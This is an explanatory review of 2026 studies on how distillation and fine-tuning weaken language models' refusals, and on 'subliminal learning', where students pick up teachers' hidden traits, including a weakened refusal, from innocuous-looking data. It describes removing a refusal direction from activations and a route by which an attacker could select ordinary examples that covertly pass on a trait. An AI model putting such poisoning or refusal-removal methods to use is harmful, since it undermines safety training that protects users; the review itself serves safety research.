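After plain-text distillation, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the original student's. After chat distillation, the similarity was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. However, the harmless prompts came from the training dataset, so their activations would probably have changed even if the model's handling of harmful requests had not.

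A small experiment on 40 harmful prompts gives more direct evidence that the direction affects refusal. Adding the original direction to the activations of students trained in plain text lowered compliance in all three, for example from 12.5% to zero in Qwen. Removing the direction from chat-trained students raised compliance from 25% to 62.5% in Gemma and from 20% to 55% in Qwen. Compliance fell in Llama, but 9 of its 40 answers had become repetitive or irrelevant.

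The researchers suggest training in plain text and deploying in chat format, but caution that nobody has tested this beyond their own settings. They used only general instructions, not code or mathematics, trained only with LoRA, and relied on automated judges.

### Refusals from a safer teacher

It might seem that a developer could prevent the loss by distilling the refusals themselves. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried this with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They collected its answers to 28,190 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three students on the text. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these prompts. The students' rates, in percent, were:

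| Student | Before | After, main run | After, average of repeated runs | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 12.4 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 |

The paper reports that all three students became less safe, but Llama's small rise in the main run was not statistically significant. The paper gives the average for Llama as 12.7%, but the four runs it lists average 12.4%. Gemma's rise was large and consistent, and training all its weights instead of using LoRA gave nearly the same result, 19.8%.

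Qwen's smaller rise in unsafe answers is partly a side effect of better language skills. Before training, many of its answers in Swahili and Javanese made no sense, and the judge counted them as invalid, not unsafe. Training reduced the share of invalid answers by about ten points, and the share of unsafe answers rose correspondingly. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese together account for about 1.8 points of the 2.6-point rise in Qwen's overall rate.

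Zhang and colleagues propose three causes that may reinforce one another. The first is "boundary" answers, which are safe but discuss a sensitive subject at length, such as a balanced reply to a question about whether Hitler had good ideas. Another language model classified 33.1% of the teacher's answers as boundary answers and 57.2% as simple refusals. Training on simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally and roughly halved Gemma's rise.

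That is the best evidence for any of the three causes, but the experiment removed the boundary answers together with the remaining 9.7% of the teacher's answers, which fitted neither category and could include replies that complied with a harmful request. Removing those replies might have helped just as much. The tests also didn't cover harmless questions that sound dangerous, which a student trained only to refuse might also refuse.

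The second proposed cause is that students amplify the teacher's weaknesses. This would be convincing only if the students failed on the prompts that o1-mini failed on, or failed less after learning from a different teacher. Zhang and colleagues report neither comparison.

They consider the third cause, general forgetting, the most important. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's score fell from 70.4% to 62.6%, Gemma's from 60.6% to 53.0% and Qwen's from 92.1% to 87.5%. But training on simple refusals lowered the mathematics scores by similar amounts while making two of the students safer, so forgetting alone can't explain the loss of refusals.

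### Copying only part of the teacher

Full imitation would be a mistake if the teacher refuses everything. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, deliberately use such a teacher and try to pass on only its behaviour on harmful requests. Their method has three steps:

1. Make a teacher by adding a refusal direction to the student's own activations at one layer, for every token. This teacher refuses 95% to 100% of harmless requests.
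2. Have the teacher refuse 160 harmless instructions, eight times each, and find the tokens whose probability the added direction raises most. At each position, the top 200 tokens get one vote. The 50 tokens with the most votes form the set $S$, which contains words such as "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful".
3. Have the student answer 100 harmful prompts, and train it on its own answers to move towards the teacher's probabilities for those 50 tokens only.

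With $p$ for the teacher and $q$ for the student, the loss at each position is

$$L = \sum_{v \in S} q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

This is reverse KL with most of the terms left out, which moves its minimum away from $q = p$. Each term is lowest when $q(v) = p(v)/e$, about 37% of the teacher's probability. If the teacher gives "sorry" a probability of 90%, the loss is lowest when the student gives it 33%.

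Li and colleagues also tried rescaling the 50 probabilities to sum to one, which makes the loss a true divergence. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 then complied with 0.21% of harmful requests, but it scored three points lower on general ability than with the standard method.

The table shows each student before and after the standard method. Harmful compliance is an average over seven test sets, and general ability is an average over tests of knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and code. All figures are percentages.

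| Student | Harmful compliance | General ability | Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests refused by teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.87 → 0.91 | 71.7 → 71.4 | 2.2 → 4.0 | 96.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.59 → 1.60 | 68.9 → 69.2 | 1.4 → 2.7 | 94.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.26 → 4.06 | 63.6 → 62.9 | 2.1 → 2.2 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.75 → 3.54 | 63.6 → 63.2 | 1.6 → 1.2 | 99.9 |

(For Qwen 2.5 7B, the paper gives an average of 1.48 after training, but the seven scores listed average 1.60.)

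The students clearly didn't learn to refuse everything as the teacher does, but the two Qwen students, whose safety improved most, refused nearly twice as many harmless requests as before. Li and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "illegal", so some of these may be ordinary answers. The requests were everyday ones, such as how to clean a showerhead, and the students might refuse more often when harmless requests sound dangerous.

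General ability held up less well when the models sampled tokens according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. With sampling, Llama 3.2 3B's score fell from 60.1% to 55.6%, mostly because of lower scores in mathematics and code.

Restricting the loss to 50 tokens helped preserve these abilities. The same Llama model averaged 41.1% on mathematics and code when the loss covered the whole vocabulary, compared with 44.9% for the standard method, even without random sampling. This comparison doesn't show how often the student trained on the whole vocabulary refused harmless requests. Training lasted only 25 updates, all on harmful prompts, and being this short may be enough to explain why the students kept answering ordinary questions.

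### How general is the loss?

The three studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| Study | Training prompts | What the student learns from | Harmful test prompts | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budathoki and colleagues | 11,435 harmless | Dataset's answers and teacher's probabilities | About 2,700 in four sets | Llama Guard 3 and two specialised classifiers |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28,190 harmful or sensitive | Teacher's text | 3,150 in one set | GPT-4o |
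| Li and colleagues | 100 harmful | Teacher's probabilities for 50 tokens, on the student's own text | Seven sets | Llama Guard 4 and one specialised classifier |

The studies' absolute rates aren't comparable. Before any further training, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 12.2% of HarmBench requests in Budathoki and colleagues' tests and 4.0% in Li and colleagues'. That gap is larger than most of the changes SafeSteer produced. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o, with human raters on 300 answers. The raters marked 136 as unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150, but these totals don't show how often they agreed on individual answers.

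Comparisons within each study are more reliable, and they support the claim that further training can weaken a model's refusals if it doesn't protect them. The drop ranges from zero to 52 percentage points, depending on the model, the format and the test. The studies don't show that distillation weakens refusals more than ordinary fine-tuning does, and they cover only models with up to 14 billion parameters.

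### Can safety examples or a preservation loss repair it?

Adding safety examples can help, but their effect depends on who writes them. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) use a frozen copy of the student to write the refusals. They tell the copy that a prompt is harmful and it should refuse, keep the answers that a safety classifier accepts, and then train the student on them without the extra instruction. For harmless prompts, the copy answers as usual. The table compares this method on Qwen3 4B with two datasets from larger teachers. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous.

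| Training data | Unsafe answers, HarmBench | Unsafe answers, StrongReject | Refusals, XSTest | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 74.5 |
| SafeChain, from DeepSeek-R1 | 43.7 | 41.2 | 2.0 | 73.9 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 selected examples | 33.7 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 74.6 |
| The student's own answers | 9.6 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 77.2 |

SafeChain's result resembles the multilingual one, since a larger teacher's supposedly safe answers made the student less safe on both tests. STAR-1 shows that this doesn't always happen. The comparison somewhat favours the student's own answers, because the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, filtered them and judged the final models on harmful requests.

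Lee and colleagues then added a preservation loss, which replaced the ordinary loss on harmless prompts with the forward KL divergence from the frozen original model. In the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, this lowered the combined rate of unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals from 29.7% to 26.4% and raised the reasoning score from 44.0% to 45.5%. The original model had a combined rate of 48.2% and a reasoning score of 45.0%. The preservation loss protects ordinary answers while other examples teach the refusals. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) divides training in the same way.

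There is less evidence for a preservation loss on the refusals themselves, and the closest test involves harmful fine-tuning, not distillation. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured the probability that a model begins its answer to a harmful request with one of 22 refusal phrases. In five models, harmful fine-tuning cut this probability from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. A defence that preserves the original model's preferences between responses and reinforces refusals recovered 63% to 83% of the drop. An opening refusal is a good sign, but the rest of the answer can still be harmful.

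Methods that use the student as its own safety teacher can only bring out safe behaviour it can still produce. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the gains depend on how often an instruction to refuse changes the original model's answer. If earlier training has overwritten the student's ability to refuse when instructed, self-distillation can teach it little.

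A repair also has to survive the next round of training. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used a teacher that had learned to be safe from the start of its training, not in a final stage. They distilled it into a standard model with 1.7 billion parameters, adding an ordinary loss on instruction data to preserve the student's usefulness. They then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics and measured how often it complied with harmful requests:

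| Model | Before mathematics training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Student with ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Student distilled on the teacher's text | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Student distilled on its own text | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The two distilled students looked equally safe before the mathematics training, but afterwards the one distilled on its own text complied with harmful requests only a third as often as the other. The two methods also used different directions of KL, so the source of the text may not be the only reason for the difference. The student distilled on its own text kept its general ability, averaging 48.2% on four tests compared with 27.4% for the teacher. But when Shang and colleagues replaced 20% or more of the mathematics data with harmful examples, it was no safer than the student with ordinary safety training.

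## Which traits pass to the student without being asked for?

A student can acquire traits that nobody meant to pass on, from training data that never mentions them. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026. In their best-known experiment, they told a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

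### A preference in a list of numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on models with public weights. Their procedure closely follows the original:

1. A system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, tells the teacher that it loves some animal and thinks about it all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
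3. A filter drops every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, until 10,000 good ones remain.
4. The researchers fine-tune the student on these answers. The student is the same model as the teacher, without the instruction.
5. They ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and count the answers that name the animal.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that named the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the best setting with the model's default system prompt. Preferences for cats, eagles and owls also transferred, but the preference for dolphins did not. Cloud and colleagues had found strong, consistent effects in OpenAI's models and weaker, less consistent ones in open models.

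To narrow down the cause, they shuffled the numbers across all of the teacher's answers. This sharply reduced transfer in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, so the signal there depends mostly on the order of the numbers. They also found no transfer between models with different starting weights.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that such experiments can't show whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept, since a student that mentions owls more often for any reason would pass the test. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note that a student with the cat trait never names the cat as its least favourite animal, which is some evidence that it acquires the preference.

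### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier, where its cause is easier to see. Kitkana and Arora repeated this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). Their network has two hidden layers and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no assigned meaning.

The teacher has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs. It learns to classify 50,000 handwritten digits, with a loss on the ten digit outputs only. This training also changes the extra outputs because they share hidden layers with the digit outputs, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher, sees only images of random noise, and learns to match only the teacher's three extra outputs. It then classifies 55.3% of real test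 digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

The student's weights between the last hidden layer and the digit outputs never changed, because the loss didn't depend on them. Training moved the student's hidden layers towards the teacher's. The student's digit outputs could use the new hidden layers because the teacher's digit outputs had started from the same random weights as the student's.

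### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this movement towards the teacher is no accident. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the teacher's weights since the shared starting point, and let $J$ be the matrix of rates at which the matched outputs change with each weight. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $J\Delta$. With a squared-error loss, one gradient step of size $\eta$ then changes the student's weights by

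$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change. If that change came from a small gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or, to a first approximation, leaves it unchanged. This holds for any inputs, including noise.

Suppose a teacher and student start with the same two weights, and training raises the teacher's by 0.2 and 0.1. If the matched output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, the teacher's output is now 0.1 higher than the student's. A step of size 0.5 changes the student's weights by 0.05 and −0.05, which makes the outputs equal. The student's second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the overall distance between their weights still falls from 0.224 to 0.212.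 If the output instead fell by 2 for each unit of the second weight, the teacher's two changes would cancel out in the output and the student would learn nothing.

The theorem assumes that the teacher and student start with identical weights, that the teacher changes only slightly, and that the student takes a single small step. The student's weights move only if the teacher's change also affects the outputs the student is trained to match. Real distillation takes many steps, and the guarantee covers only the first. In most of the number experiments, the teacher is the same model the student starts from, with an added instruction, so the teacher's weights haven't changed and the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

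Kitkana and Arora looked beyond the first step and found that on 78% of steps, the update that matched the extra outputs also pointed towards better digit recognition. The two directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075, yet this slight alignment accounts for the transfer. When they removed the aligned part of each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

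Stanton and colleagues found that sharing initial weights with their teachers didn't help image classifiers match the teachers' answers. The students learned directly from the teachers' class probabilities, so they didn't need shared weights to use that signal.

Extra outputs on noise also reveal an unusual amount about a teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, tested a more ordinary case. They trained a network on pictures of digits and clothing. The teacher was a copy of this network, further trained to confuse trousers with sandals. Students started from the original network and learned only to match the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. A student with four hidden units picked up the confusion at 41% of the teacher's rate. Wider networks picked up less, convolutional networks picked up almost none, and a simulated quantum network reached 95%. How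 much of the trait passes to the student depends on how much the hidden change affects the outputs that the loss compares.

### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning in language models is an artefact of LoRA. LoRA adds a correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their shared dimension, the rank $r$, limits how complicated the correction can be. At rank 8, the correction to a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix has about 57,000 numbers to train instead of 12.8 million.

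The table gives the percentage of answers that named the wolf, for different system prompts in training and testing.

| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | The same | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| "You are Qwen…" | None | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | The same | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 36.0 | 17.9 |

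Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also largely disappeared when the prompt changed between training and testing. Applying the correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect, so the student's preference was tied to words that appeared in every training example. A developer who tests a student under a different prompt could miss the trait.

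Blank and colleagues agree that LoRA matters but propose a more general cause. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's average activations, and this shift is called a steering vector. Adding the vector to the original model, with no instruction, produces much of the same behaviour. The vector also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. A student trained on those numbers learns a similar vector, so it also shows a preference for cats.

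Their interventions support this. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer, and undoing the student's shift along its own learned vector removed more than half the trait. Of 16 animals tested in Qwen, the four whose vectors had no effect on the original model's answers also failed to transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student made transfer stronger, which would be expected if the link between an animal and certain numbers is an accident of one model's weights.

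On this account, transfer between different models should mostly fail, because their accidental features differ. Blank and colleagues found no transfer in three models when they trained all the weights, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

### Transfer between different models

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) contradicts most of these limits. The researchers used small base models, which have had no chat training. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' filtered numbers, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from unaltered models. The first column of figures shows the share of students that gave the animal's name a higher probability than any control did. The second shows the median gain among those students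 only.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more such students than expected by chance. Transfer also occurred between OLMo models that differed in both starting weights and training text. The researchers found that some published Pythia variants that were supposed to have different starting weights did not, so they trained replacements. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, transfer also occurred when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent, at a much higher learning rate than Adam needs.

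| | Nief and colleagues | Blank and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Chat models, 4 and 7 billion parameters | Chat models, 4 to 8 billion | Base models, 160 million to 1 billion |
| Source of the teacher's preference | Instruction | Mostly an instruction | Fine-tuning |
| Measure | Answers that name the animal | Answers that name the animal | Probability of the animal's name |
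| Transfer when training all weights | No | No | Yes |
| Transfer between different models | Not tested | Tested only with steering vectors | Yes, usually weak |

Tang and colleagues' results show that transfer doesn't require LoRA, Adam or shared starting weights, since one clear success without a supposed requirement is enough to refute it. The results don't contradict the theorem, which gives conditions under which transfer must begin but doesn't rule it out elsewhere. Nief and colleagues' failures with full training show only that it didn't work in their setting. Training all the weights can also pass on preferences in the same Qwen model, given a well-chosen learning rate and up to a million number sequences instead of 10,000. Nief and colleagues' evidence that the trait depends on the prompt doesn't rely on the claim about LoRA.

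A different weakness of Tang and colleagues' study is that the transfer it found between models may not be the same phenomenon. They replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. In Pythia, training on these random numbers kept 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model, although shuffling had destroyed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. Small base models may therefore respond to simple number frequencies that matter less in large chat models. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also often came after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability.

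In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The signal is hardly hidden, because the teacher's probabilities include those for the word "bear" even when the text never mentions bears. When the loss covered the teacher's ten most likely tokens and left out 43 animal names, transfer between copies of one model fell sharply but remained above the controls, and almost nothing transferred from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one.

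Transfer also depended on which model was the teacher. The smallest Pythia model passed the liking for bears to every larger version up to 2.8 billion parameters, but picked up little of it from any of them. A test between two copies of one model is therefore weak evidence of how much that model would pass to a different model or pick up from it.

### How much of a weakened refusal passes over?

A liking for wolves is harmless, but the same route can carry a weakness in safety training. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened two teachers by subtracting a multiple of the refusal direction from their activations. Each teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a student that started as the unaltered model learned from the answers. A control student learned from the unaltered teacher's answers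 to the same prompts, which separates the effect from the damage that any harmless fine-tuning can do. The transfer ratio is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's rate} - \text{control student's rate}}{\text{weakened teacher's rate} - \text{unaltered teacher's rate}}$$

where each rate is the percentage of 100 harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer.

| Strength of the change | 0 (control) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
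|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, teacher | 1 | 14 | 45 | 94 | 97 |
| Llama 2 7B, student | 2 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 33 |
| Llama 2 7B, $\tau$ | – | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, teacher | 4 | 23 | 59 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, student | 6 | 12 | 25 | 41 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, $\tau$ | – | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

For the most weakened Qwen teacher, $\tau$ is $(60-6)/(92-4) = 0.61$. The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher was almost completely compromised, while the Qwen student weakened steadily. König and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of Llama's safety training, but two models are too few to establish this. Smaller differences, such as Qwen's rise from 6 to 12, are also uncertain because each test used only 100 requests.

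The term "subliminal" fits less well here than for numbers. The teachers wrote ordinary prose, and the filter removed only repetitive or failed answers, so the text may have contained visible signs of a more compliant teacher. König and colleagues also didn't try shifting the activations in a random direction as a control, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from the refusal direction and how much from learning from any disturbed teacher.

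### The student may acquire a different trait

Tests for subliminal learning usually look for the teacher's own trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, looked for related ones as well. They gave teachers one of 30 colours, animals, cities or trees to love, and measured how training on each teacher's output changed the probability of all 30 answers. For a teacher with trait $z$ and a possible answer $z'$, the gain is

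$$G(z,z') = \text{average over questions } q \text{ of } \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)}$$

In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more probability than the teacher's own trait. For example, a teacher that loved emerald raised the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". If the teacher's own trait had no advantage, this would happen in about 870 cases, so the students did pick up something specific. In 508 cases, at least one answer from the same group, such as the same colour family, gained more than the teacher's own trait.

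A student can barely pick up the teacher's exact preference yet shift greatly towards related answers. In one run, the teacher strongly preferred vermilion. Its student was only 1.2 times as likely as a control student to answer "vermilion", but about 500 times as likely to answer "scarlet" and about 54,000 times as likely to answer "red". The control student's probabilities may have been very small. A developer who tested this student only for a preference for vermilion would have found almost no effect.

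Some of the early change had little to do with any particular teacher. Before training, the model nearly always chose blue. After 43 training steps, "blue" had become less likely for 29 of the 30 colour teachers, and most other colours had become more likely. Differences between the students emerged later. The best predictor of the final pattern was the effect of adding each teacher's steering vector to the untrained student, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81. This fits Blank and colleagues' account, though all of the teachers and students shared a starting model.

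### Filters and added constraints

Filtering distillation data usually means reading examples and removing the bad ones. This can fail, as in the number experiments, where every example passes. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), lecture notes from an MIT course, describes how a signal can build up when no single example shows it. Suppose the instruction to love owls makes each of the teacher's answers 1% more likely. One answer is then almost no evidence of the instruction, but 10,000 answers together are $1.01^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as likely with the instruction as without it. Fine-tuning adds up the same small effects.

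The signal is also spread unevenly within an answer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much a biased instruction changed the probability of each token in the teacher's answers. On average, five tokens accounted for 67% of the total change when the trait was a liking for owls, and 71% when it was a tendency to give malicious responses. A filter could target such tokens, or score the whole dataset with and without a suspected instruction, but someone must suspect the trait first. An attacker can use the same scoring to pick examples that favour a trait from an ordinary dataset, then delete any that mention it.

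Using a teacher from another model family weakens the hidden signal in number sequences, but it protects less against traits passed through ordinary text. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive feelings about Catholicism, the United Kingdom or Stalin passed between model families through normal-looking text. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), this can happen when the prompts cover many subjects.

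Even with an added constraint on distillation, a student can do well on both the property loss and the preservation loss and still acquire a trait that neither measures. If the teacher has that trait, the preservation loss may pass it on.

Adding a second loss that keeps the student close to a model without the trait may only delay the trait's transfer. Kitkana and Arora penalised the student for departing from the untrained network's extra outputs, at full strength for the first fifth of training and then fading to zero. Similar training had suppressed unwanted traits in small language models, but here the student still reached 49.0% accuracy on digits, compared with 55.3% without the penalty. Removing the part of each update that aligned with the trait did stop the transfer, but calculating that part required 10,000 labelled digits. To do the same for an unwanted trait in a language model,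 a developer would need an equally direct test of the trait before training began.
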